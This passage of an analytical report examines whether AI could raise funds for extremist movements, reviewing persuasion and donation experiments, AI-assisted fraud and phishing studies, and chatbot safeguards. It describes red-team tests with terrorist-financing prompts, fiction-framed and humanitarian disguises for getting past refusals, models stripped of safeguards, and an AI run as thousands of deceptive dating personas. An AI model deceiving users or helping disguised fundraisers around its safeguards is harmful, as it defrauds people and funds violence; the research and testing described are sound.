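Most of the relevant experiments measure what share of people give and how much they give on average, and all of them used lawful causes. Wording can affect both, even without AI. *Do appeals to donor benefits raise more money*, a summary of a field experiment with 540,000 Alaskans, reports that people who received one version of a charity appeal were 4.5% more likely to give and gave 20% more than people who received no such appeal. Another version had no effect on average donations. So a well-chosen message can raise noticeably more money from ordinary people, but many messages probably make no difference.

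### Changing opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measured opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

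Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. For the newer GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. The advantage of conversation was about three or four points on a 100-point scale. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. These results suggest that a social media post, the usual form of an extremist appeal, makes less use of AI's persuasive ability than a private chat.

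Researchers disagree about how much it helps to tailor arguments to each person. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. An increase of that size in the odds would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

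Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of tailoring arguments and found that tailoring added an average of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and never more than one point. Their result deserves more weight because they had almost a hundred times as many participants as the debates, and the estimate from the debates was very imprecise, with a plausible range from 26% to 161%. Chappell argues in *Counterfeit Generosity* that the debates show the least that AI can do, since GPT-4 is now well behind the best models. Newer models are probably more persuasive, but not necessarily because they use personal information.

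### Getting people to pay

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model about either a real petition, on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition, or something unrelated to politics. Those who discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

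The effect on donations was much smaller. In the first experiment, participants could give some of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4 to the organisation behind the petition. Talking about the petition increased the average donation by 4.9% of the bonus, or 8 pence. The models were trying to get signatures, so they might have raised more if the researchers had told them to ask for money.

The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that led the most people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the effect on actions was concentrated among those who already did. Experiments that measure only opinions, such as the one with 76,977 people, are therefore a poor guide to fundraising. The effect on existing supporters also makes AI more relevant to extremist movements than its effect on opinions suggests, because a fundraiser doesn't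 need to convert anyone if enough sympathisers have not yet given.

AI did much better when researchers told it to ask for a donation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraising canvassers. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers assigned 2,888 people to a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude, or with an AI that discussed an unrelated topic. Each person then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

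Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the unrelated conversation, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Claude did better on both of the middle factors in the equation, as the share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average. Both increases came on top of what people gave after the unrelated conversation, so total donations with Claude were less than three times those with the canvassers.

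This is the best evidence that AI can raise more money than a skilled human, but the conditions favoured AI. The canvassers had to type, although much of their experience probably came from speaking to people, and they could not paste in prepared answers. In a related experiment on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at the speed and length of champion debaters, and its advantage over them disappeared. AI's advantage seems to have come largely from saying more in the same time, and it might not carry over to a speech at a meeting or a phone call from a friend.

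The effect on donations was also no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked them again. This was true whether participants had talked to Claude or the canvassers. An extremist movement that needs a regular income would therefore probably have to keep persuading the same donors or find new ones.

For single messages, AI's advantage is smaller. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six short social media posts for cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by humans. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide any of it among the charities. In the first experiment (658 people), the average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average post by graduate students in behavioural science received 12.7%. In the second (642 people), the average AI post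 received 13.3% and the average post by members of the public received 10.5%, even though the human writers were competing for a $10 prize.

AI posts raised 12% more than human posts in the first experiment and 27% more in the second. However, each participant saw all six posts together and had only ten cents to share out. A better post could raise more because participants gave less to the other five, so the experiments don't show how much AI would increase total giving. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion increased donations in the second experiment but not in the first. When Caffier and colleagues tailored posts to the wrong kind of reader, the posts raised no more than generic ones, and in the first experiment they raised less.

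In an experiment reported in *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which many researchers consider highly effective. A conversation with AI increased gifts to the foundation by 45.9%, and a single AI message increased them by 28.7%. All the extra money came from the favourite charity's share. A false charity could benefit from the same effect, since it only needs to win donations that would otherwise have gone to a real one.

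In all these experiments, people donated tiny sums from money the researchers had just given them. Giving up ten cents of a bonus is easier than entering card details on an unfamiliar website and paying $40 from a salary. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing AI with human writers than for predicting how much either would raise.

### Do donors give less if they know AI was involved?

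In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues gave people charity letters written by a human or by AI, some of them edited by the other. All the letters increased donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when the researchers disclosed that AI had written or edited a letter.

AI-generated images may have a similar problem. MarketSmart's *Revealing AI use can hurt nonprofit results and relationships* summarises a 2026 paper by Zhao, Zhou and Chen, who showed Facebook users the same charity appeal with the same picture. Clicks fell by about 25% when a note said AI had generated the picture. In other tests, people were less willing to give to a charity that disclosed its use of AI, and rated it less sincere. Disclosure did not have the same effect for a company that sold bags to raise money for children, which suggests that people expect more sincerity from a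 charity than from a business.

The Facebook test measured clicks, not donations, and compared a label with no label, so it does not show whether an unlabelled AI picture would raise more than a photograph. Researchers at the University of East Anglia examined 171 AI-generated charity visuals and found that people discussed technology and trust more than the humanitarian cause, according to *When charities use AI images, the public stops talking about the cause*. In a survey by Give.org, which monitors American charities, 55% of participants said they would be discouraged from giving if an appeal contained AI images and no staff member had checked it for accuracy. *Public Perception of AI-Generated Charity Appeals* reports what people said they would do, which may differ from how they respond to a convincing picture of a hungry child.

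Disclosure does not always reduce donations. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking* describes three experiments, with 345, 355 and 663 participants, in which everyone knew whether an appeal came from a human or an AI fundraiser. In the first, each person received 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into real money, and could give some to a fictional sick girl. The researchers told her story in two ways, and the AI raised more with one version while the human raised more with the other. On average across the two versions, people gave about 57 tokens to the AI and 62 to the human, a much smaller penalty than the results of Niu and colleagues would suggest. AI messages designed to pass as human did worse than openly labelled ones.

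An extremist fundraiser has no reason to disclose the use of AI, so any penalty for using it would depend on readers noticing it or platforms labelling it. A short, competent text gives readers few signs of AI use. Labels may also matter less for political appeals than for charities, because in their paper on canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

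### Paid volunteers and everyone else

The people in most of these experiments had agreed to read an appeal or hold a conversation and were paid for their time. A fundraiser first has to get strangers to pay attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much this difference matters by studying persuasion during everyday chatbot use.

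Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

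The single open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. In an imaginary vote on a basic income, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of voters and the covert campaign about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to attempt it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the argument. Even those who did changed their opinions by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the normal one and were less willing to recommend it.

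Most extremist fundraisers don't control a chatbot that people already use, so they would need to get readers of a post to start a conversation. Suppose 400 of the 200,000 people the invented campaign reaches send a message. If a chatbot persuaded an additional 6% of them to give compared with a human volunteer, the same advantage Claude had over the canvassers, the campaign would gain 24 donors. At $40 each, with 60% of the money getting through, that comes to $576. This is a worthwhile gain, but it depends on those 400 people being willing to talk.

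That estimate assumes that the movement has enough volunteers to answer everyone. Many small movements probably don't, and for them the more important comparison may be between a conversation with AI and no conversation. AI can reply at night, in several languages and to hundreds of people at once. A chatbot no more persuasive than a volunteer could still raise money by answering messages that would otherwise go unread.

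### Would the results carry over to extremist appeals?

Blazakis argues that AI-written appeals could bring in more donations because appeals for violent movements work much like commercial marketing. Both depend on a recognisable name, an emotional story and signs of trustworthiness. He expects language models to remove most of the cost of producing propaganda, tailor it to different cultures and create the impression that many people support a movement.

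The clearest benefit of AI may be translation. A group whose members speak only Arabic and English could use it to publish in Indonesian, French and Urdu within an hour. Fundraisers trying to win a diaspora's trust might no longer need to speak its language. However, Caffier and colleagues warn that models may write less naturally in languages with little training data and may misjudge the values of less familiar cultures. In such languages, AI might do worse than a human writer. Someone would also still have to distribute the translated appeal to people who can read it.

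Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that extra training could make a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a movement would not necessarily need one of the most advanced models. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. That would not deter a fundraiser who has invented a charity, although a real charity might hesitate to publish false claims.

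The effect of faked popular support is harder to assess. Hundreds of AI-written comments from apparent donors might reassure someone who is unsure whether a campaign is genuine, but none of these experiments tested that. Platforms also look for groups of accounts that behave alike, so the comments could get the campaign removed sooner. In the equation, fake supporters might increase the share who give but reduce the share that gets through.

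The small pool of possible donors is a more serious limit. Almost anyone might give to a children's charity, but few people want to fund a neo-Nazi group or Islamic State. AI's effect on action was greatest among people who already supported the cause, but many of an extremist movement's keenest supporters may already give as much as they can. Large donors like those in the French network and on DLive probably have personal reasons to give, so better wording would make little difference to them.

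Donors to a banned movement also risk prison, a risk that participants in these experiments did not face when they gave ten cents to cancer research. A persuasive chatbot can tell a sympathiser that a payment is safe, but a sympathiser who has heard how US agents took over Hamas's fundraising sites has good reason to suspect that the police are running the chatbot.

Donor fatigue, the tendency to stop giving after too many requests, is a less certain limit. In a Give.org survey, 27.9% of Americans said they would give more to charity if asked, and 14.1% said charities should approach them more often, according to The NonProfit Times' *AI Generated Info Not Swaying Some Donors*. Those answers suggest that donors could give more, but respondents may have had trusted charities in mind, and many people overestimate their own generosity. More than half of non-profit organisations already use AI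 for some tasks, according to a Google survey cited by Give.org. If lawful charities also use it to send more and better appeals, an extremist movement will face more competition for the same donors.

Distrust could make the competition harder still. If people come to assume that any picture of a bombed house might be AI-generated, they may give only to organisations they know. That would hurt a newly invented charity more than the Red Cross, but it would also hurt honest local groups that are unknown outside their own town. In the survey reported by The NonProfit Times, 59% of Americans said they usually ask questions or look for information before giving. A fundraiser could use AI to invent some of that information, including a website and annual reports, but a donor who checked an official register of charities would still not find the invented charity there.

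These limits affect some appeals much more than others. An openly terrorist group faces nearly all of them, so AI would probably do little to increase its donations. A lawful far-right group can ask its sympathisers openly, and they need not fear arrest for giving, so AI might help it get small gifts from followers who have never donated. A false humanitarian appeal avoids most of the limits, because its donors need not support the movement and believe their donation is legal. The experiments with real charities are therefore most relevant to false humanitarian appeals.

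Suppose the invented campaign is a false charity that relies on a single post, and AI increases its income by the 12% to 27% that Caffier and colleagues found. That range is probably an overestimate, since some of the difference in their experiments came from dividing up a fixed sum. The campaign would receive about $2,700 to $3,000 instead of $2,400. It would lose the whole gain if the share of donations that gets through fell from 60% to 54% at the lower estimate, or to 47% at the higher one. A platform could have the same effect by removing the post a few hours earlier, before the last few donors saw it.

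## Could AI-assisted fraud become a larger source of funds?

A false charity misleads people about where their gifts go, but it can collect only from people who want to give. A scammer who sells fake investments or fakes a romance can take money from anyone with savings, so a movement that turned to this kind of fraud would no longer depend on a small pool of sympathisers. However, a victim who has lost their savings may call their bank the same day, whereas a donor who knowingly paid a banned group will probably keep quiet.

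### Fraud before generative AI

Extremists were cheating people long before they could use chatbots to do it. The Birmingham cell, which collected money in charity buckets, and Khalilullah Yousuf both deceived donors, and courts convicted them. Anders Behring Breivik lived off selling fake diplomas. These probably deceived employers, but he didn't have to cheat his customers.

In the best-known scheme aimed at the general public, the alleged Islamic State facilitator whom US agents targeted in their 2020 operation sold face masks. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals were short of protective equipment, his website claimed to sell officially approved N95 masks worldwide. The masks were fake, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2020). The alleged targets included hospitals, nursing homes and first responders, according to CBS News' *ISIS accused of selling fake PPE online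 to finance terrorism*, and an official said the group had turned a "sophisticated online operation" to selling the masks.

This case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) brought it as a civil forfeiture action, arguing that the property belonged to Islamic State. The government seized the website and four Facebook pages, which stopped the sales but doesn't establish how much the site had earned or whether Islamic State received any of the money.

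INTERPOL's *83 arrests in landmark African operation against terrorism financing* describes a more recent two-month operation with AFRIPOL, the African Union's police body. Of the 83 arrests, 21 were for terrorism-related crimes, 28 for financial fraud and money laundering, 16 for online scams and 18 for illicit use of cryptocurrency and similar assets. Because INTERPOL counted these groups separately, the figures don't show how many of those arrested for fraud were funding a terrorist group. Officers also identified about $260 million "potentially linked" to terrorism but had seized only about $600,000, or 0.2%.

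### How AI has changed ordinary fraud

TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) puts the use of AI in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. TRM scored scams, hacking, ransomware (in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment) and the drug trade, but not terrorist financing. Only scams reached the top category, "mature".

The index is a weighted sum of scores for how much of a crime involves AI, how many stages of the crime involve it, and how advanced the AI is. Where TRM can't measure AI use directly, its experts estimate it. A rise from 28 to 54 therefore doesn't mean that AI-assisted crime has doubled, and the index doesn't measure what criminals earn. TRM, which sells AI tools to investigators, also benefits if customers think the threat is growing.

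Some of the figures behind the index are more concrete, but they also need care. The share of scam reports in which the scammer used AI has grown about 13-fold since 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so almost any use since then would look like a steep rise. Reported losses from AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but TRM warns that this figure depends on a very small base and one unusually large report. Losses reported to the FBI from "pig butchering", in which scammers befriend victims online and then persuade them to make fake investments, rose 24%, from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2025. Nobody knows how much of that increase AI caused.

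Wider use of AI doesn't always bring criminals more money. TRM found that most ransomware operations used AI in their early stages, and the number of active ransomware groups rose by 21% between 2024 and 2025, but total ransom payments stayed roughly flat or fell. More groups may have been competing for the same payments.

AI developers can describe individual scams in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese company that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The company had told these users they would meet only humans. Once they had used up their allowance, they had to buy in-app coins to keep talking. Writing that many messages in two weeks would have taken about 350 people,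 each sending one a minute for eight hours a day.

The company still had to recruit gig workers, about one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much the apps earned, so the case is better evidence of the scale of the deception than of its profits.

OpenAI found a more modest use of AI in a scam that targeted people already cheated by other fraudsters. The scammers, very likely based in Cambodia, invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the victims' money and then demanded fees. They used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York bar association, but mostly to translate messages to and from their targets. Their prompts suggested that some victims had lost thousands of dollars each, but OpenAI could not verify this.

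OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content did not appear to be the decisive factor in the scams and propaganda campaigns it had studied. How scammers reached their targets mattered a lot, and in the romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, paid advertisements seem to have brought in many victims. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in a finding that makes its product look less important to crime. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical, so they are a poor guide to how common AI-assisted fraud is.

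### Experiments on phishing and trust

Experiments can compare AI with human scammers more fairly, although nobody lost money in the ones described below. Several concern phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Personalised phishing, known as spear phishing, used to take time because someone had to research each target.

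In the largest of these experiments, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent harmless phishing emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Generic emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, with little difference between those written by a person and those written by an AI model. The click rate was 10.0% for emails that AI had personalised with public information and 24.2% for emails that people had personalised by hand.

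Humans were far better at getting clicks, but AI cost only about three cents an email, or 30 cents a click. To match that, a person would have to research and write each email for about seven cents, which nobody could do at an ordinary wage. Czybik and colleagues used free models on their own computers and made little effort to improve the results, so a determined criminal with a newer model would probably do better.

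A smaller experiment found no gap in click rates between phishing emails written by AI and those written by human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for both the experts' emails and the fully automated ones, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. With only about 25 people in each group, one extra click changes the result by four percentage points, so the experiment can't establish that AI and experts are equally good. Heiding and colleagues also tested whether an AI model could detect phishing among 381 emails. It was right 97% of the time and never mistook a genuine email for phishing.

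For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that contained varying amounts of information about their jobs. With each additional level of detail, the odds that participants said they would click rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so their answers may not match what they would do in a busy inbox.

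Getting someone to click is only a first step towards getting their money. Stealing a person's savings by feigning friendship or romance takes weeks of conversation, and AI may be particularly good at that kind of conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 volunteers spent a week exchanging messages with two partners, without knowing that one of them was an AI. They trusted the AI more than the human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI compared with 18% for the human.

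Those percentages represent ten people and four people. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may explain some of the gap. The humans had six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice and work under threat of violence. Installing a free app is a much smaller favour than sending money.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. All 34 people they interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, following scripts that AI could largely take over. The other 13%, about 40 people, managed the operation, took and laundered the victims' money, and ran the technology.

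When Gressel and colleagues did their interviews, nobody reported a compound that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. The dating apps that Anthropic found in April 2026 suggest this may be changing, at least for scams that take small payments from many people.

For an extremist movement, the division of labour matters more than the exact success rate. Few movements could house and feed 260 people to write romantic messages, but AI might make that unnecessary. The movement would still have to do the work of the other 40, which insiders considered too important to leave to software.

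### Faked identities

Fraudsters need accounts to receive their victims' money. Exchanges and online banks that never meet their customers usually ask for a photo of an identity document and then check the applicant's face on camera. AI can now fake both. According to TRM Labs, criminals sell AI-generated identity papers and synthetic faces as a service, which buyers use to open accounts or regain access to frozen funds. The US financial intelligence unit, FinCEN, issued an alert about deepfakes in 2024.

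Firms have responded with software that looks for signs of a synthetic image and tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. TRM says such checks are now standard when exchanges accept new customers. Its examples show that people sell fakes, but not how often the fakes pass these checks. Some sellers may also be cheating their customers.

TRM points out that a fake identity gets a criminal an account but doesn't hide the money, which still moves on a public blockchain. This gives investigators some help, but ordinary bank transfers leave no such public record. Even on a blockchain, the trail may end at an account in the name of an invented person. Checking documents against official records could expose an invented person but would be less effective against a stolen identity.

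Many extremist fundraisers don't need any of this, since they can use ordinary transfer companies, as Yousuf did. A fake identity is most useful to someone whose real name would cause a refusal, such as a person on a sanctions list. Even they may find it easier to pay a money mule, someone who lets others move money through their account. A mule can show a real passport and face, so software that detects fakes won't stop the mule.

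### Will extremists follow criminals?

Neves reports that members of Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$, two well-known hacking groups, are also active in violent groups within the Com. One guide that has circulated in the Com for years lists card skimming alongside instructions for extortion. A young man who learns to steal in such a network could give the proceeds to an extremist organisation if he took up its cause, without needing the organisation to teach him.

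Extremists can also buy fraud tools they can't build themselves. In March 2026 someone on a hacking forum advertised an automated system that would supposedly phone people, talk to them and rank them by how likely they were to fall for a scam. Another advertisement, which appeared on a Com channel with a version of the Islamic State flag, promised an AI assistant, still in development, that would search databases for victims. Neither advertisement proves that the tool works or that anybody has used it to fund a movement, and the flag may have been chosen more for shock than out of loyalty to Islamic State.

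Neves argues that extremists already have some of the necessary skills because they have long experience of manipulating people and avoiding moderators. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since a recruiter who spends weeks winning a lonely teenager's confidence is doing something close to what a romance scammer does.

Turning the proceeds into usable cash requires different skills. TRM had not seen AI used to launder ransomware payments on the blockchain, where automated services already handle most laundering. It considers the bottleneck to be converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which requires getting past customer checks and finding money mules. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed an attack in which an AI agent broke into a computer system, stole passwords and encrypted the data without anyone directing the technical work. The attackers, however, had not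 set up a reliable way for the victim to pay.

A criminal gang can buy these services from people it has dealt with before, but a terrorist group would be a riskier customer. A money launderer who helps a scammer may face a fraud charge, while one who knowingly helps Islamic State may face a terrorism charge and far more attention from intelligence agencies. Some launderers would refuse the work or charge more for it, although a group could hide what the money was for.

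Ideology is probably a smaller obstacle. Some Islamic State supporters objected to AI newsreaders and pictures, but using a chatbot to translate a scammer's messages doesn't raise the same religious question about images. If the allegations about the face masks are true, at least one supporter was willing to defraud hospitals. A far-right group that claims to defend ordinary people might lose followers if they learned it had defrauded pensioners, so it would have a strong incentive to hide the fraud.

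The availability of easier money may matter more. JNIM can tax a gold mine without persuading anyone to trust it. The San Bernardino attackers got $28,500 from a single online loan, without spending weeks befriending a stranger. Fraud would also be risky for a movement with loyal donors, because complaints from victims could lead the police to members who had previously attracted no attention.

These obstacles affect some extremists less than others. A small cell doesn't need a scam compound, because a few thousand dollars from one or two victims could pay for a plot like many of those in Oftedal's study. The cell might not care if the bank discovered the fraud a month later. People who were competent fraudsters before they became extremists are probably the most likely to use AI this way, because they know how to collect the money.

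A larger organisation could gain much more, but with more difficulty. TRM identified $35 billion in cryptocurrency scams in 2025. One-thousandth of that would be $35 million, more than al-Qaida's estimated annual budget before September 2001. No published evidence suggests that any extremist movement earns a sum like that from online fraud. A movement that tried would have to compete with syndicates that have thousands of workers and established ways to launder money.

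A gradual shift towards fraud could go unnoticed for some time. Police who catch a romance scammer can usually convict him without finding out what he did with the money, and the victim won't know where it went. If he gave a tenth of it to an extremist group, the case would probably be recorded as ordinary fraud.

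## Do AI developers' safeguards stop fundraising material from being made?

An AI developer can intervene before a fundraiser publishes anything, earlier than a platform or a bank can. The evidence so far suggests that leading chatbots refuse people who openly ask for help raising money for a terrorist group. The chatbots are much less likely to stop someone who asks for an ordinary charity appeal, and developers cannot supervise people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

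### Policies, refusals and bans

Developers use several layers of safeguards against misuse of commercial chatbots. The first is a usage policy, which people accept when they open an account. Anthropic's policy, for example, prohibits using its products to promote terrorism or to provide "material support" to people and organisations associated with violent extremism. The company can close accounts that violate the policy, but the policy doesn't stop users from making prohibited requests.

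In trained refusal, the developer gives the model many examples of harmful requests during training and rewards it for declining them. The model learns to recognise similar requests rather than checking a list of banned subjects, so it sometimes declines a harmless question or answers a dangerous one.

Automatic monitoring can check a whole account for misuse. Suppose a model refuses a user's request for a poster praising a banned group, and a few days later the user asks for a donation page. The second request may look innocent by itself, but software that compares the two could alert the developer's staff, who can ban the account. A ban covers only that company's services. Developers' public reports have concentrated on scams and other cybercrime, so outsiders know little about how often monitoring catches an extremist fundraiser.

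The last safeguard is reporting users to the authorities. Anthropic reserves the right to report users who try to get around its controls, according to Blazakis. Banks are legally required to report suspected terrorist financing, but here the company decides whether to report. That decision can be disputed even when lives are at stake. The family of a child critically wounded in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 sued OpenAI, claiming it had "specific knowledge" of the attacker's planning, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A draft charity appeal would give a company much weaker grounds for calling the police.

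### Two blunt requests

In the RUSI briefing, Blazakis compared the published policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which cover terrorist financing, fraud and sanctions evasion. OpenAI prohibits broad categories of misuse without naming particular laws. Anthropic has a detailed usage policy and warns that it may close a violator's account immediately and notify the police. Blazakis considered Google's policy the most specific because it cites American laws on money laundering and sanctions.

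The finding about Google may be a mistake. Blazakis quotes a policy to "prohibit fraudulent transactions" and "report suspicious activities", which sounds more like a financial company's policy than a chatbot's. Google's chatbot, Gemini, shares its name with an American cryptocurrency exchange, and Blazakis may have quoted the exchange's policy instead.

Blazakis then tested whether each company's model followed the rules, using two prompts. The first was a request for material to publicise Hamas's need for money. The second, supposedly for a novel, was a question about which businesses in a New Jersey county would be suitable for laundering drug money. All three models refused both. Gemini explained that the United States, the European Union and several other countries had designated Hamas a terrorist organisation.

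Only the Hamas prompt concerned terrorist fundraising, and it named one of the best-known designated groups. The test doesn't show how the models would respond to prompts about a group that only a few countries have designated, or an extremist movement that is legal everywhere. Blazakis describes the results as illustrative and warns that real fundraisers "will not announce themselves as Hamas". They will pose as humanitarian organisations, cultural projects or influencers. A group could ask for help with a campaign to rebuild cultural heritage and then divert the donations.

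### Larger tests of terrorist requests

Researchers have also tested chatbots with far more prompts, though mostly about violence and propaganda. In *Generating Terror* (2024), Gabriel Weimann and colleagues sent 2,250 requests related to terrorism and extremism to five AI platforms. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026), a GNET article, reports that safeguards failed at "meaningful rates" in this study and in a later one with 3,840 prompts. The later study covered recruitment, tactical advice, propaganda and attack instructions, but not financing. Developers have since replaced the models Weimann's team tested, so those results are now mainly of historical interest.

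Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorists online, ran two larger comparisons in 2026. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes the pilot, published in July, in which researchers sent almost 2,500 English prompts to 27 models. The models refused 57% of the prompts outright. They began by refusing another 15% but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker usable help that a web search would not easily find.

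Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, closely followed by MiniMax, from China. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, along with two models whose safeguards had been removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot's averages provide little information about the most popular chatbots, because only four of the 27 models were closed, meaning that people could use them only through the developer's own service. The other 23 were open-weight, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article by the organisation's director.

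The pilot covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. Its announcement does not say whether financing was among the 26.

In October the organisation published results for more than 130 models, and three in five failed. A model failed if it gave even one "complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). Every model without its original safeguards failed, so the overall failure rate depends partly on how many such models the researchers included.

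Some of the October prompts concerned financing. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. The altered version gave specific details on financing terrorism, while the standard version rejected dangerous requests. *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) also says that altered models gave detailed answers on subjects including financing. However, it cites CBS News, so it isn't independent confirmation, and it wrongly applies the three-in-five figure to altered models alone.

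The pass mark does not reliably show whether a model will help with fundraising. A model that explained how to build a bomb would fail even if it refused every request about money, and a model might give some help with financing and still score above 90.

### What the model cannot see

Suppose that after a flood, 10,000 people ask a chatbot to write a short appeal in Urdu for blankets and clean water. Ten of them intend to give the money to an extremist movement, and the rest are raising it for charities, mosques, schools or their relatives' villages. All 10,000 requests could be identical, and so could the appeals. The harm depends on who receives the money, and the crime depends on what the organiser intends, but the model cannot detect either from a request for blankets.

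If the model refused everyone, it would turn away 9,990 honest people to stop ten. Those ten would lose little, since they could write a paragraph about a flood themselves, but a village group with no staff might lose its best chance of reaching donors abroad.

Monitoring could work better if an account contained other clues, such as an earlier request for propaganda. Suppose the software identifies nine of the ten extremists and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest users. It would flag 109 accounts, about 100 of them belonging to honest people. If staff banned all 109, about eleven in every twelve bans would be mistaken. To pick out the nine extremists, staff would need to check who controlled the bank accounts and where the donations went, but the developer has neither record. The wrongly flagged users would probably include many people raising money for places where terrorist groups operate,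 because their conversations would mention the same towns and wars.

### Models without monitoring

A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it or see how people use it. People can remove any trained refusals, and versions without them are easy to find. Kitson reports that in September 2026 Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, that promoted models without censorship or security measures. Many of these repositories probably contain copies or slight variations of the same models, and the count doesn't show how many people use them.

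Removing a model's refusals makes a large difference for an openly terrorist appeal, as Llama's scores show, but almost none for the flood appeal, which the standard version would have no reason to refuse. An extremist who used the modified version for the flood appeal would mainly gain privacy, because police who later investigated the campaign would have no account at an AI company to ask about.

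Hadley argues that open-weight models without safeguards suit terrorists well because they are cheap, simple and easy to obtain. He agrees with sceptics that terrorists prefer such technology. But his organisation has so far found no evidence that extremist groups use these models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This may be because commercial chatbots are more convenient and already answer most harmless-looking requests.

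Some open-weight models are too large to run at home, such as Hadley's example of one with 2.8 trillion parameters, so users have to reach them through a hosting company. Hadley wants hosting companies to check customers who run altered models on a large scale, which could restore some of the monitoring that the original developer has lost. These checks would miss a fundraiser who needs only a few paragraphs, because a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 1/350 as many parameters, can run on an ordinary computer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that small models can also be persuasive.

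### Marks of origin

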